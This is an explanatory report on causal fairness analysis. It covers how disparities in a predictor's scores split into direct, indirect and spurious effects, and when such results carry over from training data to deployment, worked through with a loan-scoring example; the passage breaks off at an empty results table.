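# When fairness results from training data hold in deployment: the causal mechanisms the two must share

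## Causal models, group disparities and a loan example

Algorithmic fairness is the study of bias in automated decisions. Much of the practical work is testing. An analyst runs a predictor, such as a model that scores loan applications, on records of past cases and compares the results across groups that differ in a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. These records normally come from the same source as the training data. They do not include the people the predictor will later score, and different circumstances may have shaped those people's incomes, jobs and paperwork. Whether the test result holds for them depends on the causal processes behind the past records and the new cases, so research on this question uses tools from causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies causes and effects.

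Lending illustrates the problem well because lenders routinely test their models for discrimination. Practitioners quoted in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) broadly agreed that this testing is necessary, but their methods varied widely. Some named the adverse impact ratio (one group's approval rate divided by another's) and the standardized mean difference (the difference between groups' average scores, divided by the scores' standard deviation), and looked at whether a gap was statistically and practically significant.

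Suppose a lender runs such a test and finds that one group's average approval score is well below another's. The lender wants to know whether the same gap will appear among next year's applicants. A significance test measures how easily the gap could have arisen by chance in the sample. It can't settle the lender's question because it assumes that new applicants come from the same process as the old ones, which is what the lender doubts.

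### Structural causal models

Different processes can produce the same gap. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) illustrate this in *Causal Fairness Analysis* with a stylized version of the well-known admissions case at the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate exceeds women's by 14 percentage points. In one account, the university ignores sex, but women apply more often to arts and humanities departments, which admit a smaller share of applicants. In another, the department doesn't affect the chance of admission, and the university favors men.

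A structural causal model states such an account exactly. It has a list of observed variables, a set of unobserved background variables, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The function that produces a variable from its direct causes and its background variables is that variable's *mechanism*. The background variables are its *noise*, and the way they vary across a population is the *noise distribution*. For the admissions case, let X be 0 for women and 1 for men, let D be 1 for a science department and 0 for arts and humanities, and let Y be 1 for admission. The mechanisms for D and Y are:

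D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + λX, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + αX + βD, otherwise 0

U_D represents the applicant's inclination towards science, and U_Y represents the impression left at the interview. The two are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side of each inequality is the probability of a 1.

With λ = 0.2, α = 0 and β = 0.7, half of the women and 70% of the men apply to the sciences, and the university admits 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 45% of women and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 59% of men. With λ = 0.2, α = 0.14 and β = 0, it admits 10% of women and 24% of men. The gap equals α + λβ, which is 14 points in both cases. An analyst who knew only the gap could not tell the two models apart, but one who compared admission rates within each department could. If a later cohort of women applied to the sciences as often as men did, λ would fall to 0. The gap would then vanish in the first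 model, where the university ignores sex, but stay at 14 points in the second, where it favors men.

The model includes the noise distribution as well as the functions. If a new interview style concentrated U_Y at low values, admission rates would rise even though the formula for Y had not changed.

Analysts rarely know the functions, so they usually assume a causal diagram instead. The diagram has one node per variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a dashed two-headed arrow between variables that share unobserved causes. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out an influence that an arrow would only allow for.

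Two more concepts let us use the model to answer "what if" questions. An *intervention* replaces one mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms and the noise unchanged. The *potential outcome* Y(x), often written with x as a subscript, is the value that Y takes for a given person when an intervention sets X to x. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a unit, such as a person at a particular moment, as one setting of all the background variables. Those values and the functions determine everything else, both in the actual world and under any intervention.

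Setting X can give a different result from observing it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, construct a company that hires on education alone, in a society where education makes people less religious. In their simulated data, the hiring gap between believers and non-believers is 100 percentage points. Yet intervening on a person's belief would not change the hiring decision. Education is a *confounder* because it affects both belief and hiring, and belief does not cause it.

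Many readers find it odd to talk of intervening on someone's race or sex. Plečko and Bareinboim accept that nobody means to do this literally; they use the idea to separate the routes by which a disparity arises. Separating these routes requires assumptions. Loftus and colleagues point out that two sets of structural equations can imply the same result for every intervention but different accounts of what would have happened to the same person under two different interventions. Even with unlimited data on outcomes, the analyst needs further assumptions to choose between them.

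### The standard fairness model

A complete diagram of every field in a loan file would be hard to draw and harder to defend. Zhang and Bareinboim proposed a template, the *standard fairness model*, that only asks the analyst to sort the variables by role. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use a version that includes the prediction alongside the true outcome:

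- X is the sensitive attribute, with x0 for the baseline group and x1 for the comparison group.
- Z holds the confounders, which go along with X without being effects of it, and which affect the mediators or the outcome. Age is a common example.
- W holds the mediators, which X affects and which in turn affect the outcome or the prediction, such as education or employment.
- Y is the true outcome, for instance whether a borrower repays.
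- Ŷ is the prediction, computed from X, Z and W.

Z and W can each contain many variables, and the analyst need not specify how the variables within each set affect one another. For COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, X is race, Z is age and gender, and the mediators W are juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge.

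Differences between groups can reach the prediction by three kinds of path. The direct path runs from X to Ŷ and exists only if the predictor uses the sensitive attribute itself. The indirect path runs from X through W to Ŷ. Spurious paths run from the confounders Z, either straight to Ŷ or through W. They are called spurious because X does not cause the disparities they produce, but those disparities are as real as any others for the people they disadvantage.

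Plečko and Bareinboim link the direct effect to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which bars using the protected attribute in a decision. The other causal routes fall under disparate impact. This doctrine covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group, but it may excuse a practice that a business can show to be necessary.

The template assumes that the sets of variables share no hidden common causes, except that X and Z may. This assumption is strong for a true outcome such as repayment, since family wealth could affect both a borrower's employment and ability to repay. It is easier to satisfy for predictions, because the lender knows every input to Ŷ, so no hidden cause can link the mediators to it. A hidden common cause of X and W would still invalidate the analysis.

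### Total disparity and its three parts

The *total disparity* in the prediction is the average in the comparison group minus the average in the baseline group:

Total = E[Ŷ | x1] − E[Ŷ | x0]

When a high score is good for the applicant, a negative total means group x1 does worse. Researchers also call this quantity the total variation or the parity gap. The same formula with Y in place of Ŷ gives the disparity in the true outcome.

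To divide the total by route, one needs a potential outcome in which X takes different values on different paths. Write Ŷ(x1, W(x0)) for the prediction a person would receive if the predictor took the person to be in group x1 while the mediators had the values they would have had under x0. Write Ŷ(x1) for the ordinary case in which both the predictor and the mediators respond to x1. The three parts are then:

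Direct = E[Ŷ(x1, W(x0)) | x0] − E[Ŷ(x0) | x0]

Indirect = E[Ŷ(x1) | x0] − E[Ŷ(x1, W(x0)) | x0]

Spurious = E[Ŷ(x1) | x1] − E[Ŷ(x1) | x0]

The direct effect starts from members of the baseline group and changes only the group value given to the predictor. The indirect effect then lets their mediators change too. The spurious effect holds X at x1 for everybody and compares people who are actually in group x1 with those in x0, so that only the confounders differ. When the three effects are added, the middle terms cancel and leave E[Ŷ(x1) | x1] − E[Ŷ(x0) | x0]. Setting X to the group people are already in changes nothing, so this difference is the total disparity.

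Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, defines the indirect and spurious effects for the transition from x1 to x0 and subtracts them from the direct effect. This report reverses the signs of both, so that all three effects run from x0 to x1 and add up to the total.

In the admissions model, which has no confounder, the direct effect on admission is α and the indirect effect is λβ. The 14-point gap is therefore entirely indirect if the university ignores sex, and entirely direct if it ignores the department.

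None of these averages requires an actual intervention. Under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, each is a sum over quantities that an analyst can estimate from ordinary records:

E[Ŷ(a, W(b)) | c] = Σ E[Ŷ | a, z, w] · P(w | b, z) · P(z | c)

The sum runs over all values z of the confounders and w of the mediators, and a, b and c each stand for x0 or x1. The factors correspond to the routes. The predictor receives a, the mediators receive b, and c determines which group's confounders are used. Zhang and Bareinboim derived formulas of this kind for each of the three effects.

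The order of the steps is a convention. Zhang and Bareinboim give a version of the decomposition that changes the mediators before changing the group value given to the predictor. In a linear model the order makes no difference. If the predictor gives the same mediator more weight in one group than in the other, the two orders can divide the same total differently between the direct and indirect paths.

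The direct and indirect effects also depend on who is in group x0, because they average over its members. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire women than men among younger applicants, and 20 points more likely among older applicants. Half of all applicants are young, so the direct effect over the whole population is zero. But the women who apply are younger on average than the men, and the direct effect averaged over women alone is 3.6 points in favor of being male. The two results differ because of the age mix, since the hiring rule is the same in both calculations.

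The total disparity can be near zero even when the direct and indirect effects are large. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, these effects were each about 0.8 in size and had opposite signs, and the total disparity was less than 0.01. A lender who saw only that total would not know that a change to either path could open a very large gap.

### Group fairness measures

Most tests in practice use measures that ignore the causal paths. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, holds when the groups receive positive predictions at equal rates. *Equalized odds*, introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), holds when the groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. *Predictive parity* holds when positive predictions are correct equally often in every group.

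For a yes-or-no prediction, demographic parity is equivalent to a total disparity of zero. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet it by approving well-qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the groups default at different rates. Equalized odds avoids both problems by comparing the groups separately among people who would repay and among those who would default.

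Here, "predictive parity" requires only that positive predictions be right equally often across groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that some authors also require this of negative predictions.

A predictor generally cannot satisfy all of these measures at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the constraint as an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · (1 − FNR)

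FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and p is the share of the group with a positive outcome. In the Florida data on COMPAS that Chouldechova analyzed, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal in both groups, then by the identity, the FPR for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants. Predictive parity and equalized odds therefore cannot both hold when p differs between groups, unless the predictor is perfect or otherwise degenerate.

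Hardt and colleagues call a measure of this type *oblivious* because it depends only on how X, Y and Ŷ vary together. They also prove that there are causal structures that people might judge very differently but that no oblivious test can tell apart. An oblivious measure can show that a gap exists, but an analyst needs the causal model to know which process would have to change for the gap to change.

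### The loan example

A small loan model is enough to trace a disparity from one setting to another. It has no confounder, so Z is empty and there is no spurious path. The only mediator, W, is a verified income record, with W = 1 if the lender could confirm the applicant's income and W = 0 if not. Suppose people in group x1 more often work for cash or for several employers at once, so fewer of them have income a lender can confirm. The prediction Ŷ is an approval score between 0 and 1.

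| Group | Share with a verified record | Score with a record | Score without a record | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The averages weight each score by the share of the group that receives it:

Group x0: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

Group x1: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

As a structural causal model, with X equal to 0 for group x0 and 1 for group x1, the example needs only two mechanisms besides the one for X:

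W = 1 if U_W < 0.7 − 0.2X, otherwise 0

Ŷ = 0.4 + 0.4W − 0.1XW

U_W is uniform between 0 and 1 and represents all the unobserved factors that determine whether a record can be verified, such as an employer's bookkeeping and whether the applicant keeps payslips. The predictor has no noise, so the same inputs always give the same score. The last term of its formula is the direct path. Among applicants with a verified record, it makes scores 0.1 lower for those in group x1. A rule that used the sensitive attribute this openly would invite a claim of disparate treatment, but the example includes the term so that the direct path is not empty.

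The averages of 0.68 and 0.55 describe scores, and the gap may be very different once a lender uses a cutoff to turn scores into decisions. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) give an extreme example, in which past hiring rates of 49% for women and 51% for men lead an accurate model to score every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a cutoff of 0.5, the company hires all the men and none of the women, so a disparity of 2 percentage points becomes one of 100. In the loan example, any cutoff between 0.7 and 0.8 would approve every applicant in group x0 who has a verified record and nobody in group x1.

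The lender chose the scores in the table, and they stay fixed unless the lender changes the predictor. The lender does not control the shares of 0.7 and 0.5. They come from the mechanism for W and its noise, which represent how people in each group earn their money and what proof of income they can provide.

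## What training data and deployment must have in common

In the loan example, next year's gap will match last year's if the lender keeps its scores and each group's share of verified records stays the same. A real loan file has confounders and many mediators, but the reasoning is similar. A disparity measured in the training setting also holds in deployment if the two settings share:

- the predictor, which computes Ŷ from X, Z and W
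- the mechanism for the mediators, f_W, and the distribution of its noise, P(U_W)
- the mechanism for the sensitive attribute and the confounders, f_XZ, and the distribution of its noise, P(U_XZ)

X and Z have a joint mechanism because the standard fairness model allows them to share hidden causes. The condition applies to the expected values of the total disparity and each of its three parts, so results from finite samples will still vary by chance.

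Training data and deployment need not share the mechanism that produces the true outcome Y. In a recession, next year's borrowers might default far more often than last year's. The predictor would become less accurate, but its scores would stay the same unless the applicants' features changed too.

This differs from the usual assumption in supervised learning, where a model learns from cases with known outcomes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, describe that assumption as training and test cases sharing a single probability distribution of features and outcomes. A common relaxation, *covariate shift*, lets the distribution of features change while the relation between features and outcome stays fixed. Under covariate shift, a predictor can stay as accurate as before for every kind of applicant while the gap between groups grows,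 because more members of one group may now be of a low-scoring kind. A lender who checks only that the model is still accurate could therefore miss a change in the disparity.

### The setting indicator

To compare two settings, Plečko puts both into one structural causal model and adds a variable S, the *setting indicator*, that selects between them. In Plečko's paper, one value of S stands for the real world and the other for a generative model, such as a language model, that can produce a person's features as well as the outcome. The same notation works for any two settings with the same causal diagram. Here S is either "tr" for training or "dep" for deployment:

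(X, Z) = f_XZ^S(U_XZ)

W = f_W^S(X, Z, U_W)

Y = f_Y^S(X, Z, W, U_Y)

U ~ P^S(U)

The superscript means that S determines which version of a function applies, and the last line means that S also determines the noise distribution. Y is whichever outcome the analyst is studying. If Y is the prediction, f_Y is the predictor.

The noise must be listed separately because it can change while the functions stay the same, as with the new interview style in the admissions model. Lu and colleagues classify this as a type of distribution shift.

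S actually consists of three switches, S_XZ, S_W and S_Y, which an analyst can set separately. This makes it possible to describe hybrid cases, such as people and mediators from the training setting with the outcome mechanism from deployment. Write Direct(r, s, t) for the direct effect when r selects the mechanism for (X, Z), s the mechanism for W, and t the mechanism for Y:

Direct(r, s, t) = E[Y^t(x1, W^s(x0)) − Y^t(x0, W^s(x0)) | x0, S_XZ = r]

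Direct(tr, tr, tr) is then the direct effect in the training setting, Direct(dep, dep, dep) is the direct effect in deployment, and Direct(tr, tr, dep) is the direct effect in the hybrid just described. The indirect and spurious effects also have a version for each setting.

### Splitting a change by path and by mechanism

Plečko's Theorem 1 splits a change in disparity in two ways. The first split is by path. The total disparity is the sum of the direct, indirect and spurious effects in each setting, so the change in the total is the sum of their changes:

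ΔTotal = ΔDirect + ΔIndirect + ΔSpurious

The second split is by mechanism. Each effect's change becomes a sum of three steps, and each step replaces one mechanism. For the direct effect, the steps are:

Outcome step = Direct(tr, tr, dep) − Direct(tr, tr, tr)

Mediator step = Direct(tr, dep, dep) − Direct(tr, tr, dep)

Confounder step = Direct(dep, dep, dep) − Direct(tr, dep, dep)

The hybrid terms cancel when the steps are added, leaving the deployment effect minus the training effect. Three paths and three mechanisms give nine terms.

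The effect along a path can depend on mechanisms outside that path. A new mechanism for the mediators can change even the direct effect, which by definition does not run through them, because the direct effect is an average over people with different mediators. In the loan example, the predictor treats the groups differently only when the applicant has a verified record, so the size of the direct effect depends on the share of people in group x0 who have one.

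The order of the steps is partly a matter of convenience. Plečko replaces the outcome mechanism first because an analyst can then keep real features and use the generative model for the rest. The reverse order would require estimating how the real world produces many mediators at once. The total change is the same in any order, but the amount attributed to each of the three steps can differ.

### When only the outcome mechanism matters

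Corollary 2 of the same paper assumes that both settings share f_XZ, P(U_XZ), f_W and P(U_W). The mediator and confounder steps are then zero for every effect, so an effect can change only if the outcome mechanism does.

The confounder step compares these two quantities:

Direct(dep, dep, dep) = E[Y^dep(x1, W^dep(x0)) − Y^dep(x0, W^dep(x0)) | x0, S_XZ = dep]

Direct(tr, dep, dep) = E[Y^dep(x1, W^dep(x0)) − Y^dep(x0, W^dep(x0)) | x0, S_XZ = tr]

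The expressions before the vertical bar are identical, so the averages could differ only because the first line averages over members of group x0 in deployment and the second over members in training. The function f_XZ maps each value of U_XZ to a group and a set of confounders. Because this function and the noise distribution are the same in both settings, the same values of U_XZ place a person in group x0, and those values occur with the same probabilities. The members of x0 therefore have the same mix of confounders in both settings, and the two averages are equal.

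The mediator step compares the second of those quantities with this one:

Direct(tr, tr, dep) = E[Y^dep(x1, W^tr(x0)) − Y^dep(x0, W^tr(x0)) | x0, S_XZ = tr]

Now the people and the outcome mechanism are the same, and only W^dep(x0) and W^tr(x0) could differ. A person with given background values would have the same mediators under either version because f_W is the same, and those background values are equally common because P(U_W) is the same. The outcome mechanism therefore receives the same inputs with the same frequencies, so the averages are again equal.

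That leaves the outcome step, which the assumptions do not restrict. The proofs for the indirect and spurious effects work in the same way.

The proof also relies on U_W being independent of U_XZ, as the standard fairness model assumes. Suppose instead that family wealth affected both where applicants live, a confounder, and whether they have savings, a mediator. The distributions of U_W and U_XZ could then each be the same in both settings while the relation between U_W and U_XZ changed, so the mediator step might not be zero.

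### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The corollary applies directly when an analyst compares past outcomes with a model's predictions for the same people. One value of S then stands for the process that produced the recorded outcomes, and the other stands for the predictor. Both cases use the same records, so the mechanisms for X, Z and W are the same. If the disparity in predictions differs from the disparity in outcomes, the difference must come from how the predictor turns features into predictions.

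The admissions model shows how large this difference can be. With λ = 0.2, α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, the university admits 40% of women and 62% of men. Of the 22-point gap, 10 points are direct and 12 are indirect. An accurate model would score each applicant at their true probability of admission, which is 0.1 or 0.2 for arts and humanities applicants and 0.7 or 0.8 for science applicants. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would admit all science applicants and nobody else, which means it would admit 50% of women and 70% of men. The direct effect would fall from 10 points to zero, and the indirect effect would rise from 12 points to 20, even though every applicant chose the same department as before.

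The cutoff causes all of this change. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under the standard fairness model, the score with the smallest expected squared error has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the true outcome.

This comparison also has a legal use. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim propose that when a path counts as a business necessity, such as a university's use of the applicant's choice of department, the effect along it should be the same for the prediction as for the true outcome. By that standard, a university could defend an indirect effect of 12 points in the example but not one of 20.

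The lender in the loan example instead wants to know whether a predictor's disparity among past applicants will recur among future ones. Because the predictor is fixed, the outcome step is zero, but the mediator and confounder steps may not be.

| Mechanism | Past outcomes compared with predictions for the same people | A frozen predictor's results for past applicants compared with future ones |
|---|---|---|
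| (X, Z) | Same by construction | May differ |
| W | Same by construction | May differ |
| Outcome or prediction | May differ | Same by construction |

The corollary assumes, without justification, that the mechanisms for (X, Z) and W are the same in the training data and in deployment. Real records describe people who applied at a certain time and place, and whether they resemble next year's applicants is an empirical question. The assumption is easy to overlook because a predictor that runs on real records does take its features from the real world.

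### A weaker condition that is enough for averages

The condition at the start of the section is stronger than a group comparison requires. Plečko's Proposition 3 gives the reason. It extends the formula for estimating effects from records by marking the setting that each factor comes from:

E[Y^t(a, W^s(b)) | c, S_XZ = r] = Σ E^t[Y | a, z, w] · P^s(w | b, z) · P^r(z | c)

As before, a, b and c each stand for x0 or x1, and the sum runs over all values of z and w.

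The proof first divides the people in group c by their confounders, which gives the factor P^r(z | c). It then uses the *counterfactual unnesting theorem* from *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) to replace the nested outcome Y^t(a, W^s(b)) with a sum over the mediator's possible values w. Under the standard fairness model, among people with the same confounders, the mediator a person would have is independent of the outcome they would have if the mediator were set to w, so the expectation separates into a product. The same independence lets the analyst estimate each factor from people who actually belong to the relevant group and setting.

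With a frozen predictor, the first factor is the lender's own scoring rule and is the same in both settings. The effects then depend only on the other two factors, so they carry over if, for both groups:

P^tr(w | x, z) = P^dep(w | x, z)

P^tr(z | x) = P^dep(z | x)

Shared mechanisms and noise distributions guarantee these equalities, but the equalities can also hold when some of those differ. They don't involve P(x), the share of applicants in each group. Suppose the lender opens new branches and group x1 grows from 10% to 40% of applicants. The process that generates X has changed, so the original condition fails. The average score over all applicants falls from 0.667 to 0.628. But if the share of verified records within each group is unchanged, the gap between the groups stays at 0.13.

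Group sizes do not matter for these effects because each is an average over the members of a particular group. They would matter for an effect averaged over all applicants, because the overall mix of confounders depends on how many people belong to each group.

The formula also gives the terms that each effect depends on when the predictor is frozen:

| | P(w given x0, z) | P(w given x1, z) | P(z given x0) | P(z given x1) |
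|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Indirect effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spurious effect | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total disparity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A change that affects only the mediators of group x1 does not change the direct effect, but it may change the indirect and total effects.

Even this weaker condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two changes could cancel out and leave the total disparity unchanged. But a lender would have no reason to expect that.

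Medical and social researchers combine data from different settings in a similar way. Rudolph, Levy and van der Laan (2019), in *Transporting stochastic direct and indirect effects to new populations*, estimate a variant of the direct and indirect effects for a site with no recorded outcomes. They assume that people with the same covariates, intermediate variable and mediator have the same average outcome at both sites. The outcome model can then come from the first site and the covariates from the second. Researchers have to defend this assumption for an outcome such as illness, but it holds automatically when the outcome is the output of a frozen predictor. The lender can therefore calculate next year's disparity from the new applicants' features alone, before any of them has repaid a loan.

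### Claims about individuals

A claim about a particular person requires more than matching group averages. Suppose a rejected applicant in group x1 has no verified record, and we ask whether they would have had one as a member of group x0. In training, as before, members of x0 have a record if U_W is below 0.7, and members of x1 have one if it is below 0.5. Suppose that in deployment the rule for x0 is the same, but members of x1 have a record if U_W is at least 0.5. The shares of each group with a record are still 70% and 50%, so the weaker condition holds and every average effect carries over.

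The answers about the applicant differ greatly between the two mechanisms. Under the training mechanism, members of x1 without a record have values of U_W between 0.5 and 1. The 40% of them with values below 0.7 would have had a record in group x0. Under the deployment mechanism, members of x1 without a record have values below 0.5, so all of them would have had a record in group x0. Their actual score is 0.4 under both mechanisms, but as members of x0 they would have averaged 0.56 under the training mechanism and 0.8 under the deployment mechanism.

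These answers hold the person's U_W fixed while X changes, following the general rule for counterfactuals in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). A table of how often W occurs in each group doesn't show how U_W connects a person's actual record to the hypothetical one.

Even before deployment, data alone cannot settle causal questions about fairness, as Loftus and colleagues noted. When the available causal knowledge does not settle them either, an analyst can still look for a range of answers. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) samples many models that fit both the records and the plausible causal diagrams, and reports the range as an interval.

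To make individual claims about future applicants, a lender therefore needs training data and assumptions that support such claims about past applicants, and the functions and noise must be the same in deployment as in training. The full condition ensures the second requirement because it gives a person with the same background values the same actual and hypothetical mediators in both settings.

### Transportability and selection diagrams

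The condition for a frozen predictor is one case of a broader problem. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a theory of when a causal finding from one population can be used in another, which they call *transportability*. They observe that earlier work mostly listed threats to such a transfer and seldom stated the assumptions that would justify it.

Their main tool is the *selection diagram*. The analyst starts with the causal diagram that the two populations share and adds an extra node with an arrow to every variable whose function or noise distribution might differ. By omitting an arrow, the analyst claims that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. Plečko's setting indicator is such a node. For a frozen predictor, a diagram with no arrow from S to W or to (X, Z) expresses the full condition. If the node has arrows to every variable, the populations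 might have no mechanism in common, and findings from one would be of no use in the other.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that the observed data do not always determine where the arrows in a causal diagram belong. In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where language proficiency scores are different. Language proficiency doesn't affect the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which does affect the outcome and hasn't been measured. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn language skills earlier, the researchers can use the Los Angeles result as it is. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers may need to adjust it. Both explanations fit the same data, so choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data.

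*Counterfactual Transportability* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the theory to counterfactual quantities. It gives a necessary and sufficient graphical condition for transferring such a quantity, and an algorithm that applies the condition. If the algorithm fails, the analyst cannot transfer the quantity from the available data without further assumptions.

### What makes the assumption plausible

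A lender can rarely write down f_W or list everything in U_W, but often knows where the records came from and what has changed since. The lender can use that knowledge to judge each term of the weaker condition.

P(z | x), the mix of confounders within each group, stays the same if the training and deployment applicants are drawn from the same population. A lender that starts advertising to students will attract younger applicants, perhaps more so in one group than in the other. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a simple case in which New York's residents are older than those of Los Angeles, but people of the same age respond to a treatment the same way. Researchers can reweight the age-specific results to match New York's age distribution. The lender can do the same with the loan results if only age has changed and P(w | x, z) is the same as before at each age.

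P(w | x, z) also depends on how the lender records the mediators, since W is the entry in the file, not the underlying fact. If the lender stops accepting scanned payslips and checks a payroll database instead, some applicants will lose their verified record even though their income hasn't changed. In the trial with the language scores, a change in how scores relate to age did no harm because language had no effect on the outcome. But a predictor uses the recorded value directly, so a similar change can alter its output. P(z | x) may also change if the lender changes how it records a confounder, such as an applicant's home district.

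Time can affect both terms. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim describe the noise distribution as a summary of the world outside the model, which in the loan example includes tax rules, the job market and employers' bookkeeping. A test on last year's applicants is better evidence about next year than a test on applicants from before a recession, even if the lender has served the same towns and used the same forms throughout.

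Both terms also depend on how people are selected into the data. Data on approved borrowers alone can have a different mix of confounders and mediators from the full pool of applicants. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) finds that a model's average performance is generally not stable under such selection. Pearl and Bareinboim treat selection as a separate problem because it comes from the design of the sample, not from a difference between populations.

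Finally, P(w | x, z) is safe only if using the predictor does not change the mediators. In Pearl and Bareinboim's medical example, once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers rush to sell products that lower it, and cholesterol levels in the population change. Loan applicants may respond similarly if they learn that a verified income record raises their score. Some will ask their employers for payslips, while people who work for cash may have no one to ask. The lender collected the test data before anyone used the predictor, so those data do not show this response.

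## Measuring the disparity in training data

In the loan example, the average score is 0.68 in group x0 and 0.55 in group x1, so the total disparity is −0.13. To split it, the lender needs one more average: the score that members of x0 would receive if the predictor took them to be in x1 while their income records stayed as they are. The 70% with a verified record would score 0.7, and the other 30% would still score 0.4:

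0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

The direct and indirect effects are then:

Direct = 0.61 − 0.68 = −0.07

Indirect = 0.55 − 0.61 = −0.06

There is no spurious effect here, so these two add up to the total.

The direct effect comes from the scoring rule, which subtracts 0.1 from the score of every applicant in x1 who has a verified record. Members of x0 would lose 0.07 on average under that rule, because 70% of them have a record. The indirect effect comes from the share of applicants with a verified record, which is 20 percentage points lower in x1 than in x0. A record adds 0.3 to the score of an applicant in x1, so the indirect effect is −0.06.

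The gap left after removing the direct path depends on which rule the lender then uses to score everybody. It is −0.06 under the rule for x1 and −0.08 under the rule for x0, where a record adds 0.4. Changing the mediators before the group value, the other order that Zhang and Bareinboim allow, likewise gives an indirect effect of −0.08 and a direct effect of −0.05. An analyst should therefore state the order along with the numbers.

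### Estimating the effects from records

A real loan file has too many combinations of features to tabulate this way, so the lender has to estimate the averages with statistical models. Before fitting any, the analyst chooses the graph by deciding which variables are confounders and which are mediators, and people can reasonably disagree about these choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) describe a city where neighborhood depends on race because of historically segregated housing, which would make neighborhood a mediator. The same gap in scores would count as spurious under one graph and indirect under the other.

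The analyst then fits models for the averages and probabilities in the identification formula. Mediators can be numerous and hard to model, so Plečko and Bareinboim weight the records instead. Their estimate of the direct effect is:

Direct ≈ (1/n) Σ [f(x1, z, w) − f(x0, z, w)] · P(x0 | z, w) / P(x0)

The sum runs over all n records, and f is the predicted score. The weight at the end measures how much more common the features z and w are in group x0 than among all records. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, half from each group. Of the 600 with a verified record, 350 are in x0, so each of the 600 has a weight of (350/600)/0.5, or about 1.17. If changing the group from x0 to x1 lowers the scores of these 600 by 0.1 each and leaves the other 400 unchanged, the formula again gives −0.07. The individual terms also show which records drive the result. In the COMPAS data, a small minority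 of defendants drove the direct effect.

If the analyst simply puts fitted models into the formula, their errors carry over to the answer. With flexible models, such as gradient-boosted trees or neural networks, Plečko notes that the resulting error generally shrinks more slowly than ordinary sampling error as the data grow. The remedy is a *doubly robust* estimator. To estimate E[Y(a, W(b)) | c], it adds up three terms for each record and averages the sum over all records:

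Term 1 = 1(X = a) / P(c) · P(c | Z) / P(b | Z) · P(b | Z, W) / P(a | Z, W) · [Y − μ(Z, W)]

Term 2 = 1(X = b) / P(c) · P(c | Z) / P(b | Z) · [μ(Z, W) − ν(Z)]

Term 3 = 1(X = c) / P(c) · ν(Z)

Here 1(X = a) is 1 for members of group a and 0 for everybody else. The function μ is the fitted average outcome for members of group a with given confounders and mediators, and ν averages μ over the mediators of group b at given confounders. Term 3 is the uncorrected estimate, and terms 1 and 2 correct it using the differences between the fitted averages and the actual records. With enough data, the estimator gives the right answer if either the outcome models (μ and ν) or the models of group membership, such as P(b | Z), are correct.

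Plečko uses *cross-fitting*, which means fitting each model on one part of the data and evaluating it on another, so that memorization of the records doesn't mask a model's errors. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, calculated from how much the summed terms vary across records.

Estimation is easier with a frozen predictor because the lender knows the scoring rule, so μ equals the score exactly and Term 1 is zero. For the direct effect, b and c are both x0, and ν cancels out of the other two terms. The lender can therefore estimate this effect without fitting any model, by taking the files of group x0, changing the group to x1, scoring them again and averaging the change in score. With the 1,000 applicants above, the estimates and their 95% intervals are −0.07 ± 0.004 for the direct effect, −0.06 ± 0.018 for the indirect effect and −0.13 ± 0.021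 for the total. Like the earlier significance test, these intervals do not account for a change in the mechanism for W before deployment.

Plečko applied the estimator to three American surveys, using 8,192 records from each. The effects below are on the outcomes people reported, in percentage points. In the two health surveys, x0 stands for white people and x1 for African-American or Hispanic people. In the income survey, x0 stands for men and x1 for women.

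| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
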